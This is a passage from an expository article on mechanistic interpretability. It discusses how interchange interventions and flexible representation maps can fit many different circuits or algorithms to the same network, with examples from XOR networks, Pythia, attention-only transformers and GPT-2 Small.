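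Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for a place in the network where it might run. XOR has many algorithms. One computes "a or b" and "a and b", then checks that the first is true and the second false. Another computes "a without b" and "b without a", then checks whether either is true. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions. Both scored perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

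Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates. This is slightly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks with the same weights.

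The totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits can differ only by a connection that does nothing. The OR and AND labels for the adding neuron are both poor approximations of counting how many inputs are 1, which a single logic gate can't express. Some of the 85 circuits may also be separate neural routes that all work, which would make each a correct but partial account of the network. But these points don't explain how two different algorithms could both pass the swap test. Choosing the simplest or sparsest candidate also didn't leave a single explanation in these experiments.

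### Maps that can fit almost any program

Interchange interventions depend on a map between parts of the network's activations and program variables. Distributed Alignment Search looks for this map among linear directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function.

They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some set of activations exists for every possible output. The agreement is perfect because the map itself can identify the input from its activations, compute the program's answer after the swap, and supply activations that make the network give that answer.

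Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps. They tested Pythia language models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their program has one variable, which records whether the names recur in the same order or in reverse. With a flexible map, the program reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored close to 100% throughout training. Linear maps scored close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

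### The same task in different networks

Different networks can also use different mechanisms for the same task. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) found this with a simplified version of the name task. Each prompt contains two names followed by a repeat of one of them, and the network must return the other. The networks have no MLP layers and were trained on all 60 prompts possible with a vocabulary of six names.

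A network with one layer and one head could only narrow the answer to the two names, giving each a probability of about one half. With two heads in the same layer, it was always right. One head mainly raises the logits of both names, while the other mainly raises the right name's logit and lowers the wrong name's. If each head changes each logit by one unit, the right name ends up with 2 and the wrong name with 0. This split is only approximate, because the second head also raises both logits a little.

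A network with two layers of one head each performed comparably but worked differently. Its first layer moves information from the two earlier names to the repeated name. The second layer uses this information mainly to determine where to attend. GPT-2 Small solves the full task with a longer chain that involves several kinds of head. Adhikari suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complicated than a task requires because those models must also do many other tasks.

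A program that returns the name occurring only once would give the right answer for all three networks. But it would not show whether a network adds two heads' outputs or passes information between layers, and a program head that worked in one network could be useless in another.

### Choosing between explanations

Testing on new inputs removes some false matches. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its score was low. A map that has memorised the answers for particular names can't use them when the names change. Fresh prompts gave the same protection in the search for sparse circuits. New inputs can't distinguish between two explanations that agree on every input in the domain, as the algorithms for XOR do.

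Another response is to allow only linear maps. The Pythia results give some reason to do this, since the linear map's score rose as the model learned the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds support by reporting that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable in a non-linear form. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations, so the restriction could miss a real variable in some networks. Sutter and colleagues also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map, too, can learn part of the task.

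*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can find variables that the network doesn't use. It gives the hypothetical example of a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject along a direction that later layers ignore. Another direction determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can combine the two directions.

Suppose the first number in an activation is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the model prints "are" if the second number is positive and "is" if it is negative. "The man next to the counter" gives $(-3,-1)$ and "The woman next to the counter" gives $(3,-1)$, so both continue with "is". Replacing the first sentence's component along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ with the second sentence's adds 3 to both numbers. The result is $(0,2)$, so the model prints "are". The swap seems to show that gender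 controls the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it.

The model's ordinary answers would be enough to rule out this particular program, because no competent model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "are". A false variable is harder to detect when the program's ordinary answers are right. *Parasite Features* reports such variables in syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than the usual rotations. This is a good reason not to rely on high swap accuracy alone. But a linear search may not find a match for every program, as Lu and colleagues' control with a subtracting network showed.

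*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and a program under corresponding interventions does not necessarily determine where the network represents each variable. A researcher deciding which component to edit also needs to know that location.

A third option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues argue that this is reasonable if the goal is to predict or control the network and each explanation makes that possible. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the same motion using different quantities. The comparison fits less well when two circuits imply different results for removing a particular head from the full model, because the two formulations make identical predictions. In that case an experiment can rule out one of the circuits, and there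 is no need to accept both.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their tiny networks may not be representative of language models. They add that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should explain why.

### One complete account or many exact ones

How much this matters depends on what the programs are for. Hayes and colleagues name a complete symbolic characterisation of language models as a goal for future research, which would let researchers read, change and test a model's logic as they do with ordinary algorithms. Hayes and colleagues want programs even for heads that a model can work without, because those heads may still help predict how the model handles new data.

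They say that no model's attention heads are fully characterised yet, and they expect richer programs and more rounds of revision to help. But even perfect programs for all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small would replace only the query and key weights, which are about 11% of the model's parameters. A complete account would also have to translate the rest, as Huang and colleagues' decompiler does for some small models trained on single tasks.

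Somani doesn't expect a trained transformer to reduce to a single program. Transformers compute with continuous quantities and overlapping representations, and several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The alternative is a collection of programs, each exact for one mechanism on one declared domain. Software engineers similarly prove that one routine in a web browser uses memory safely without trying to prove that the browser will never crash. Under this approach, it doesn't matter if other explanations also fit, as long as the chosen one is correct throughout its domain and a solver would have found any exception.

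Hayes and colleagues work with unmodified models and ordinary text, but their programs are approximate and could miss a head's rare behaviour. Somani's proofs hold without exception within the domain, but at GPT-2 scale they cover one task, on 1,280 prompts, in a model altered for the purpose. Constructing a bracket circuit is still future work.

Exact programs for individual circuits also may not explain a whole model, even when combined, because the proofs apply only to a circuit running alone. If a quote circuit and a bracket circuit both used MLP 0 and wrote to the same final vector, proving each correct separately would not guarantee that either gave the right answer when both ran together.
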